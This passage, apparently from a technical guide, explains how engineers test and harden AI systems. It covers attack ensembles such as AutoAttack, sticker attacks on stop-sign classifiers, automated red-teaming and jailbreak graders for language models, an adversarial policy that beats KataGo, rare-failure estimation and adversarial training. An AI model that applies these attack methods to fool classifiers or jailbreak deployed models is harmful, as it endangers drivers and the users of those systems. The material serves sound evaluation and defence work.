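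Combining the attacks matters because most of them fail badly on some network. On one CIFAR-10 network, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 89.5%, while the second and third attacks both brought it to zero. On another, FAB fooled the network on none of the pictures it had labelled correctly, but Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. The attack with the DLR loss was the most dependable and was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best of the four.

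Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks with no random component. It gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and came within 0.03 percentage points of the
 reported result for the other, which had taken 180 restarts. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8 of those.

AutoAttack also changed the ranking of defences. One defence had a reported accuracy of 68.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.0% for a network from Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack reduced the first to 36.5% and the second to 44.0%, so the apparently weaker defence was better. When every defence faces the same attacks and limits, its score no longer depends on how hard its own developers tried to break it.

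Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test rather than the ultimate attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, covered more than 120 defended models by 2022. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known accuracy, which may come from a stronger attack. Fixed attacks can't adapt to an unusual defence, so engineers also need attacks designed for it.

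### Signs of a weak attack

A successful attack proves a failure, but a failed one gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. As Carlini and Wagner point out, that bound may be of no use if the attack is weak. The following results suggest that someone has chosen the wrong attack, set it up badly or made a mistake in the code:

- FGSM fools the classifier more often than PGD does at the same limit. PGD can take the same step and then improve on it, so it should do at least as well.
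- An attack without gradients beats one with full access to the weights. On the digit network from Mądry and colleagues, with an ℓ2 limit of 2, one run of PGD left accuracy at 79.6%, but Square Attack brought it down to 16.7%.
- Extra restarts keep lowering the result. In the same test, PGD reached 67.4% with 10 restarts and 59.8% with 100, so stopping at any of these points would have been arbitrary.
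- Accuracy stays high at an absurdly large limit. Mądry and colleagues criticise a reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.7. An attacker who may change every value by 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, which leaves the classifier to guess.
- Many entries in the gradient are exactly zero, or the result changes sharply when the engineer multiplies all the logits by a constant.
- Random noise of the allowed size does about as much damage as the attack.
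- The altered pictures exceed the limit, or stop working when the engineer saves them with whole-number colour values. These faults make an attack look stronger than it is.

Running an attack for more steps doesn't necessarily make it stronger. Croce and Hein found that the loss under ordinary PGD usually stopped rising after a few steps, so a report of 1,000 steps may be little evidence of a strong attack. It is more informative to run different kinds of attack and count an image as a failure if any of them succeeds.

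### Stickers, patches and real roads

The attacks so far give the classifier exactly the pixel values that the attacker chose. On a real road, the distance, angle, light and camera all change those values, and a finely tuned pattern may stop working. Kurakin and colleagues showed that some changes to printed pictures still worked when photographed. An attacker can also prepare for the variation.

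To do this, the attacker simulates many views of the altered sign and raises the average loss over all of them:

maximise (1/K) × [ J(T₁(x + δ)) + J(T₂(x + δ)) + … + J(T_K(x + δ)) ]

Each T is a random transformation, such as a tilt, a blur or a change in brightness. At every step, the attacker averages the gradients over the K views and moves the pattern in that direction. A change that works in only one view contributes little to the average, so the search tends to find patterns that work in many. This method, called expectation over transformation, also works against classifiers with random components, for which Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step.

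To design stickers for a sign, the attacker keeps most of the sign fixed and allows any printable colours in a few small areas. If the attacker also averages over many background photographs and positions, a single printed patch may work in scenes the attacker has never seen.

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A classifier misread the sign in most of the video frames.

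A complete driving system is harder to fool than a classifier that sees one frame at a time. The system first has to find the sign in the scene, and it can combine many frames before deciding what the sign is. Suppose a car films a stop sign in 60 frames and registers it after 5 correct readings. If stickers cause a misreading in 80% of frames, independently of one another, the car will still register the sign on more than 99% of approaches. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real errors are correlated and the attacker would do better than this. But the stickers would have to work at almost every distance from which the car could read the sign in time to brake, and the car might have a map that shows the stop. Engineers therefore need to measure how often the car fails to stop, as well as how often the classifier misreads a frame.

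## Search for failures in language models and agents, and estimate how rare they are

The email assistant needs a different kind of search from the road-sign classifier because text has no equivalent of PGD's small steps. Some methods use gradients to choose tokens, but Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that these methods often produce gibberish, which reveals little about the failures ordinary users will meet.

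A language model also usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the assistant might fail on the same email only once in 1,000 runs. An agent may fail only after several steps, for example by searching the mailbox, opening an old message and then sending it to an outsider. Testers therefore have to run the whole assistant, often many times, and check what it did.

### Propose, test, score, update

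Adversarial testing of this kind is known as red-teaming. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to US military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union. *STAR* (2024) uses the term for any method that probes a system adversarially to learn how it might fail. Most such methods repeat four steps:

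1. Propose a set of inputs.
2. Run the model or agent on them.
3. Score each result for the failure in question.
4. Use the scores to choose the next inputs.

In Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), human testers made 38,961 recorded attacks on models of three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless were harder to attack at larger sizes. The other kinds of model, including one that had only been prompted to be harmless, showed no such trend.

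Human testers are slow and expensive, so Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions for another. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the questions. A smaller model, trained on conversations that people had labelled, estimated the probability r that each reply was offensive. The team compared four ways of writing questions:

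- **Prompting alone.** Gopher continued a list of questions to ask someone. Of 500,000 questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew replies that the grader called offensive.
- **Prompting with examples.** Each new prompt contained five earlier questions, chosen with probability proportional to e^(10r). A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 0.1. This drew more offensive replies, and the questions stayed about as varied.
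- **Fine-tuning.** Further training on the questions that had worked gave a similar success rate with less variety.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The question-writer earned a reward that rose with r and paid a penalty for drifting too far from its original way of writing. With the weakest penalty, over 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply.

That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the question-writer repeatedly exploited one weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". A high success rate is useful for studying a known weakness, but finding out how many different weaknesses exist requires varied questions. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) tries to keep the questions varied by also rewarding those that differ from earlier ones.

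Evolutionary search keeps the most successful inputs, changes or combines them, and discards the rest. The same method can be applied to the models that write the inputs. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) trained a population of these attackers over several rounds, and they tended to switch topics when the target resisted. An engineer should therefore count the attempts on each topic separately, since few failures on a topic may only mean that the attackers switched to others.

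Human and automated testers find different things. In an existing collection, 36% of the questions written by paid human adversaries were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those that Gopher wrote from a prompt alone and at most 19% of those it wrote after reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues present automated search as an addition to human testing and don't claim that it finds every failure.

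### How graders miscount failures

These success rates depend on the grader, which is usually another program. A grader that counts harmless replies as failures makes an attack look stronger than it is, and one that misses real failures makes the model look safer than it is.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured both errors. They applied 17 jailbreaks to four models and had five people rate how fully each reply met the forbidden request. They treated the median ratings for 1,361 replies, on a scale from 0 to 1, as correct. In the table, a positive average error means that the grader overstated the jailbreaks' success. The rank correlation measures how closely the grader's ranking of the jailbreaks by strength matched the human ranking, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

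| Grader | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI moderation API | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The phrase search counts every reply that isn't an explicit refusal as a success. It even tended to rank the weaker jailbreaks above the stronger ones. Souly and colleagues say this is because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make its answers worse. When they tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate for an attack that translated requests into a little-used language, the replies were mostly empty or incoherent. The moderation service can miss successful jailbreaks, because it looks for harmful language and a dangerous answer can be written in neutral words.

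The StrongREJECT rubric has a language model decide whether the reply is a refusal and rate how specific and convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings run from 1 to 5 before being rescaled to between 0 and 1. A reply rated 2 for specific and 4 for convincing gets (0.25 + 0.75)/2, or 0.5. A fluent reply with no usable content correctly gets a low score.

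Souly and colleagues tested their own grader, StrongREJECT, but Mu (2026) tested it independently in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. It ranked second of six graders on both of two sets of replies that people had labelled. Five of the graders need an underlying language model, and Mu used the same one for all five. The best grader was JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on the first set and 3.9% on the second. JADES's developers built the first set, so its result on the second is better evidence.

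Accuracy alone can make a grader look better than it is. In the second set, 73 of the 330 replies are real successes, so a program that called every attack a failure would be 78% accurate. The grader from JailbreakBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests, was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

Newer graders can also undercount jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combined three automated graders and compared the result with human labels on 600 attempts. The combined grader agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of attempts, but it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. Its false-alarm rate was below 3% in every subject except chemical threats, where it was 7.6%.

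If an engineer knows a grader's error rates, a short formula gives the success rate that it will report:

reported rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

where p is the true success rate, s is the share of real successes that the grader catches and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. Suppose two attacks each truly succeed 10% of the time and the grader catches 80% of successes. If f is 3% for one attack and 15% for the other, the grader reports 10.7% and 21.5%, and the second attack looks twice as strong. Solving for p gives a corrected rate, (reported − f)/(s − f).

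The correction needs human labels for each attack and each model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that two success rates from the same grader may not be comparable, because the grader's errors can differ between models and between kinds of attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found such differences. It also found that graders that had done well on ordinary harmful text did much worse on replies to adversarial prompts.

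Automated search makes the problem worse by favouring inputs that fool the grader. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming*, the grader gave a toxicity probability of 0.9871 to a polite reply explaining that cats cannot be friends with people. The same paper reports that none of its human participants got a reply scoring above 0.5, but with such a grader this is weak evidence of whether people or automated search find more real failures.

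When failures are rare, false alarms far outnumber them, as in scanning. If one reply in 10,000 is a real failure and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the others, at most about 1% of its flags are correct. People then have to read the flagged replies, or at least a random sample of them. They should also read some of the replies the grader passed, because that is the only way to find the failures it missed.

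*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) also found that language-model judges sometimes reported a successful attack when the agent had not carried out the attacker's action. In two balanced samples, the judges agreed with human inspectors on 94% and 98% of cases, and every disagreement was a false report of success. The email assistant's specification avoids this error by relying on the tool log.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

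Another way to search for failures is to train an opponent against the system. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go-playing program. Their attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. It had grey-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output but could not see the weights.

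KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a new network with random initial weights, by making it play a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When the adversary planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary would have lost every early game to the full program, so they started it against an old, weak version. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they gave it a stronger opponent or let KataGo examine more positions before each move.

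The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The trick relied on the scoring rules used for computer Go, and KataGo won all 1,000 test games when it was given a simple rule against passing early.

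Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against KataGo with that rule in place, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the protected version playing without look-ahead. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting.

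KataGo was harder to beat when it looked further ahead. But even when it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

The attacker played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it lost the ring of stones. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in over 90% of games.

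The result shows that a system can outplay every human in normal games and still lose to a weak opponent that has trained against it. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but KataGo had practised against a strong opponent throughout its training, so one might have expected it to be unusually robust. People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw. Long use without an incident is therefore weak evidence that a system has no such flaw. Later attempts to repair KataGo only partly succeeded.

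### What a test without failures proves

Suppose engineers run the email assistant on 300 randomly chosen emails and see no failures. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. With a million uses a day, there could still be up to about 10,000 daily failures.

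When a large number of trials, n, produces no failures, the 95% limit is about 3/n, so showing that the assistant fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

An attacker can also exploit a 1% failure rate by trying repeatedly, because 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of causing at least one failure. But the attempts may not be independent. If 1% of emails always cause a failure and the rest never do, resending a harmless email will never work, while sending 100 different emails again has a 63% chance of causing a failure.

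These limits do not hold against an attacker, because attackers do not pick emails at random. Suppose one email in a billion always makes the assistant leak private mail. Three million random trials would almost certainly miss it, and the engineers would correctly report an average failure rate below one in a million. An attacker who found such an email could send it to every user and succeed every time. The ring attack on KataGo similarly steered the game towards positions that hardly ever arose in ordinary play.

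### Testing where failures are likely

Random testing takes a lot of trials even when nobody is attacking. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that must crash less than once in 100 million miles. A company would have to drive the car at least that far to be reasonably confident that it meets this standard. For 95% confidence, the 3/n rule requires about 300 million miles without a crash.

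The tests used two simulated agents, one that drove a car around randomly generated tracks and one that kept a humanoid body standing. After fewer than 300,000 training runs, the humanoid typically fell once in 110,000 runs. A 95% chance of finding even one fall by random testing would have required more runs than training did.

Uesato and colleagues solved this by using weaker versions of the same agent to learn where failures happen. The agent fails often early in training, and the developers already have records from this stage. The researchers used these records to train a predictor f(x), which estimates the probability of failure from the starting condition x, such as the shape of the track. They then drew many starting conditions at random, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

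| Agent | Runs to first failure, random testing | Runs to first failure, with predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The table gives medians over five agents of each type, calculated separately for each column. For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Rerunning the starting conditions that had caused falls during training took about 10,000 runs to find a failure. On one humanoid, this method never found a failure, perhaps because the agent had learned to handle those cases.

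The method assumes that the finished agent's failures are related to those of its earlier versions. This held in the two simulations, but it may not hold for a language model whose safety training removes the common failures and leaves unrelated ones.

### Estimating the rate of a rare failure

A search aimed at difficult cases finds failures quickly but exaggerates how common they are. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each result a weight. If p(x) is the probability of a starting condition in normal use and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate over n runs is

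P̂ = (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)]·cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1% of tracks have very tight bends, and the car crashes once in 1,000 runs on those tracks and never on others. The true crash rate is 1 in 100,000, so 10,000 random runs would probably include no crash. If engineers use tight tracks in half of the runs, they can expect about five crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 5 × 0.02/10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

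Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x) times the square root of the true failure probability. If two tracks are equally common in normal use but one is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, that one should therefore appear in the test 10 times as often as the other. They used the predictor in place of the true probability. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, they needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

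If the predictor gives a very low risk to conditions in which the agent does fail, the test will rarely include them, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at worst doubles the amount of testing, and using the estimate from those tests if they turn up several failures.

Another method, splitting, estimates a rare failure rate by breaking the failure into a series of less rare steps. Engineers might run a car on 1,000 random tracks and keep the tenth on which it came closest to the wall. They then generate 1,000 new tracks from the same distribution, restricted to those at least as dangerous as the safest track they kept, and keep the worst tenth again. If they repeat this and the car crashes on a tenth of the tracks in the fifth round, the estimated crash rate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, after 5,000 runs.

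Subset simulation and similar methods need a graded signal, such as an agent's distance to a wall, to show which runs came close to failing. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether the agent failed, and argue that subset simulation would not work well with such a binary signal. For a language model, the probability of a forbidden reply can serve as a graded signal even when the model never gives that reply during the test.

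### Forecasting failures after release

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted failures across far more prompts than they had tested. They used what they call the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. A prompt the model nearly always refuses might still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, which a single reply would probably not reveal.

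The forecast depends on the worst few prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = C·n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants. They fit the constants to the ten worst prompts in the test and extend the curve to larger n. The formula has some support from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

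For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts Q(100) is 0.0045% and Q(1,000) is 0.09%. Their negative logarithms are about 10 and 7, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.7. The next values are 4.9 and 3.43, which give a Q(10,000) of about 0.7% and a Q(100,000) of about 3%. The engineers would then expect that if the released model receives 100,000 such prompts, one of them will work about 3% of the time, although no prompt in the test came close to that rate.

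In the main experiments, the prompts asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 of them and checked the forecasts on 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and their base versions. To save computation, they usually measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence.

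Forecasts of the worst prompt's elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, because some of the other forecasts were very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, or about 250-fold. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. A smaller, more realistic test sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error in that test was only about 1.5-fold.

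Many small risks can add up. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each runs once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Forecasts of this total risk based on 1,000 test prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or about 20-fold.

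An engineer could use such forecasts to judge whether a failure is likely to appear in the first week or the first decade, but not to set a precise limit. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, and real services handle far more. They also assumed that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. They did not study attackers who adjust their prompts to the model's replies, so the forecasts don't cover prompts that a determined attacker might construct.

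### When to stop an adaptive search

Testers rarely set their plan in advance. They look at some results, concentrate on whatever seems weak and stop when they think they have seen enough. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it invalidates ordinary statistical tests. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the tester looks once, at a time chosen beforehand, but a false alarm is eventually certain if the tester checks after every result and can go on indefinitely.

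Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, present a test that remains valid no matter how the tester chooses cases or when the tester stops. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a minimum share of normal use (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a threshold q. They test the hypothesis that no such group exists.

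The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the system on every case. Suppose q is 90% and the tester bets that the true success rate in some group is 70%. Each success multiplies the stake by 0.7/0.9, about 0.78, and each failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3. If the system succeeds 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the tester expects no profit, whichever cases they choose. If it succeeds more often, the tester expects a loss.

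By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a 5% error rate, the tester can declare a failure mode as soon as the stake reaches 20. Three failures in a row are enough, because they bring the stake to 3³, or 27. Four failures and five successes are also enough, because they bring it to about 23.

Passing the system takes longer. Before starting, the tester sets a budget of m cases in which to find a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid test can do better than chance at passing a system before the m-th case, because the tester might still find a weakness. From then on, a second stake is placed on the system doing better than q on the cases the tester selects. If q is 90% and the bet is on 95%, each success multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, so it takes 56 successes in a row for the stake to reach 20.

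The tester can therefore stop the search with a verdict once either stake reaches 20. They can stop earlier, for example if the money runs out, but the result is then inconclusive.

Zhou and colleagues simulated systems with and without a weakness in chemistry, using questions from GPQA, a science test. An adaptive method, which used earlier answers to guide its testing, found the weakness much more often than methods that followed a fixed plan. When the location of the weakness was known in advance, 15 to 25 cases were typically enough. In a second experiment, they audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from medical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive method concentrated on the categories where the system did badly, even though it had not been given the categories.

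A pass means only that this tester's strategy did not keep finding a failure mode. In the simulations, testers with fixed plans often passed systems that had one. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass implies general robustness if the budget grows without limit and the strategy is sure to find any failure mode that exists. Real testers can seldom show that their strategy meets that second condition. The guarantee also depends on correct scores. A grader that wrongly fails 15% of good replies could make a flawless system fail an audit at the 90% threshold.

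The minimum group size matters even more for security. Users would soon notice failure modes that cover 5% of normal use. An attacker needs only one email that works, and that email could belong to a group far too small for the audit to consider. Engineers can use the test to decide when to stop looking for common weaknesses, but for attacks they can report only which kinds they tried, how much effort they spent and what they found.

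## Train the model to withstand the attack

When PGD finds many road signs that the classifier gets wrong, engineers can retrain the classifier on attacked pictures. Adversarial training does this continuously, generating new attacks against the network as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with one-step attacks in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues developed the version that most later methods build on. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues still call it the most widely used way to make networks more robust.

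### Training on the worst allowed picture

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss J on the training pictures. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the highest loss that an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in S(x) of J(θ, x′, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing x′ from the perturbation set S(x), and the developer solves the outer one by choosing the weights. If the result is close to zero, almost no allowed change can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses. Developers approximate the inner maximum with PGD:

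1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD against the network's current weights to find an altered version of each picture with a high loss.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the altered pictures and move the weights to lower it.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the new weights.

Step 3 treats the altered pictures as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which picture is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for deep networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily.

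For CIFAR-10, they used seven PGD steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. They saw no need for restarts because each picture gets a new random starting point every time it is reused in training. This produced the defended CIFAR-10 network described earlier, which had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

Adversarial training also needs larger networks, because the boundary between two classes has to avoid a whole region around each picture. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small digit-recognition networks against PGD, the networks gave every picture the same label, although networks of the same size had learned to classify unaltered digits well.

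The main drawback is computing time. With ten attack steps, each update takes eleven forward and backward passes through the network, ten to alter the pictures and one to change the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact figure. An ordinary update takes about as much computation as three forward passes, and an attack step takes about as much as two, because it needs the gradient only for the pixels. With the extra calculations of TRADES, the training method the paper uses, an update takes about as much as 27 forward passes, or nine times as much as an ordinary one.

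### Balancing accuracy and robustness with TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019. They split robust error into the pictures that a network mislabels even without an attack and those it labels correctly until an allowed change alters the answer. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, under 20 steps of PGD, these shares are 12.7% and 41.5%. TRADES has a separate term for each:

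J(x, y) + β · max over x′ in S(x) of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

Here p(x) is the network's list of probabilities for the labels. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered pictures. The second rewards giving the altered picture the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is correct.

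Suppose a network with two labels gives "stop" a probability of 90% on an unaltered sign and 60% on the attacked version. The first term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and the divergence is about 0.23. With β = 5 the total is about 1.24, so most of the loss comes from the divergence. A larger β puts more weight on robustness and usually lowers clean accuracy.

Developers have to tune β for each network. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered both clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 94.4% to 93.1%, and robust accuracy, from 71.3% to 70.7%.

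### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that prolonged adversarial training can make a model less robust on new pictures, whereas in ordinary deep learning, longer training usually does not harm accuracy on new pictures. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, reducing the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the data. The error rate on attacked test pictures fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, but rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling.

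A developer can recognise robust overfitting by this growing gap between the training and test curves. Rice and colleagues found it on all four image datasets they tried. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, robust error at a limit of 4/255 rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5% by the end of training.

The simplest remedy is early stopping. The developer regularly measures robust accuracy on pictures held out of training and keeps the weights that scored highest. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights, smoother learning-rate schedules and several ways of varying the training pictures. None of these did much better than early stopping on its own. Adding unlabelled pictures sometimes produced a more robust network, but the results varied widely from one pass over the training data to the next.

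Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent advantage of newer methods. The reported robust error of 43.4% for TRADES depended on stopping early, and it rose to 50.6% when the method was trained to the end. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 43.2%. Rice and colleagues, who ran these comparisons, chose the stopping point using the test pictures. This makes their best results look slightly better than they would on new data, but the same applies to their best result for TRADES.

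### The collapse of one-step training

Replacing PGD with FGSM cuts the work from eleven passes per update to two. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way with large limits, the networks learned to handle only the narrow range of pictures that FGSM produces, and they had no resistance to PGD.

Later versions start FGSM from a random point and can work well. The RobustBench leaderboard lists a quickly trained network from *Fast is better than free* with a robust accuracy of 43.2%, compared with 44.0% for the much larger network of Mądry and colleagues.

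However, this kind of training can suddenly fail, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment in which it happened on the ninth pass through the data with a limit of 16/255. Typically, accuracy under PGD drops almost to zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises, so a developer who plots only the FGSM curve will think training is going well. Robust overfitting, by contrast, develops over many passes and also affects training with PGD.

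Lin attributes the collapse to shortcuts that defeat the one-step attack without making the network robust. An early sign is a growing number of FGSM-altered pictures that fail to mislead the network. Training on these pictures further distorts the network's decision boundaries, which produces more of them. Lin reports that suppressing such pictures prevented the collapse. Whichever version they use, developers can run PGD on a few hundred held-out pictures after each training pass and go back to the last good weights if accuracy falls.

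### Progress on CIFAR-10 since 2017

The table shows how robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255 has risen, according to RobustBench. It gives each network's year of publication, which was 2018 for the one by Mądry and colleagues. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width.

| Year | Main change | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
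|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Plain adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | Larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.20% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 1 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.25% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.11% | 66.10% |
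| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

Synthetic images made the largest difference after 2020. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so developers generate more with another network, usually a diffusion model. With the same architecture, robust accuracy rose from 57.1% without synthetic images to 70.7% with 50 million good ones, though other parts of the training also changed. The quality of the images matters too, since those 50 million gave a better result than 100 million had two years earlier.

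Larger networks also scored higher. Three networks from one 2021 paper, each trained with 100 million synthetic images, reached 58.5%, 63.4% and 66.1%, from smallest to largest.

Wu and colleagues separated the effect of model size from the effect of longer training. Their smaller transformer had a robust accuracy of 71.3% after 2,000 passes and 72.5% after 6,000. A larger one, with a clean accuracy of 95.8%, reached 72.2% after 2,000 passes and 75.0% after 10,000. The 75.0% is higher than any best-known robust accuracy on RobustBench, but the developers measured it themselves and the model is not on the list.

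Without these resources, robust accuracy has improved little since 2018. In 2026, Gonçalves and colleagues applied plain adversarial training to a small network and measured a robust accuracy of 44.3%, about the same as the 2018 entry. Their addition, which rescales the network's internal activity, raised it to 47.3%.

For its "best known" column, RobustBench also accepts results from outside researchers who design attacks for a particular model. These results matter because AutoAttack alone can overstate a model's robustness, as it did with MeanSparse, which adds a step that removes small variations in a trained network's activity. With MeanSparse added, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and appeared to set a record. A better attack cut this to 73.10%, below the network's 73.71% without MeanSparse.

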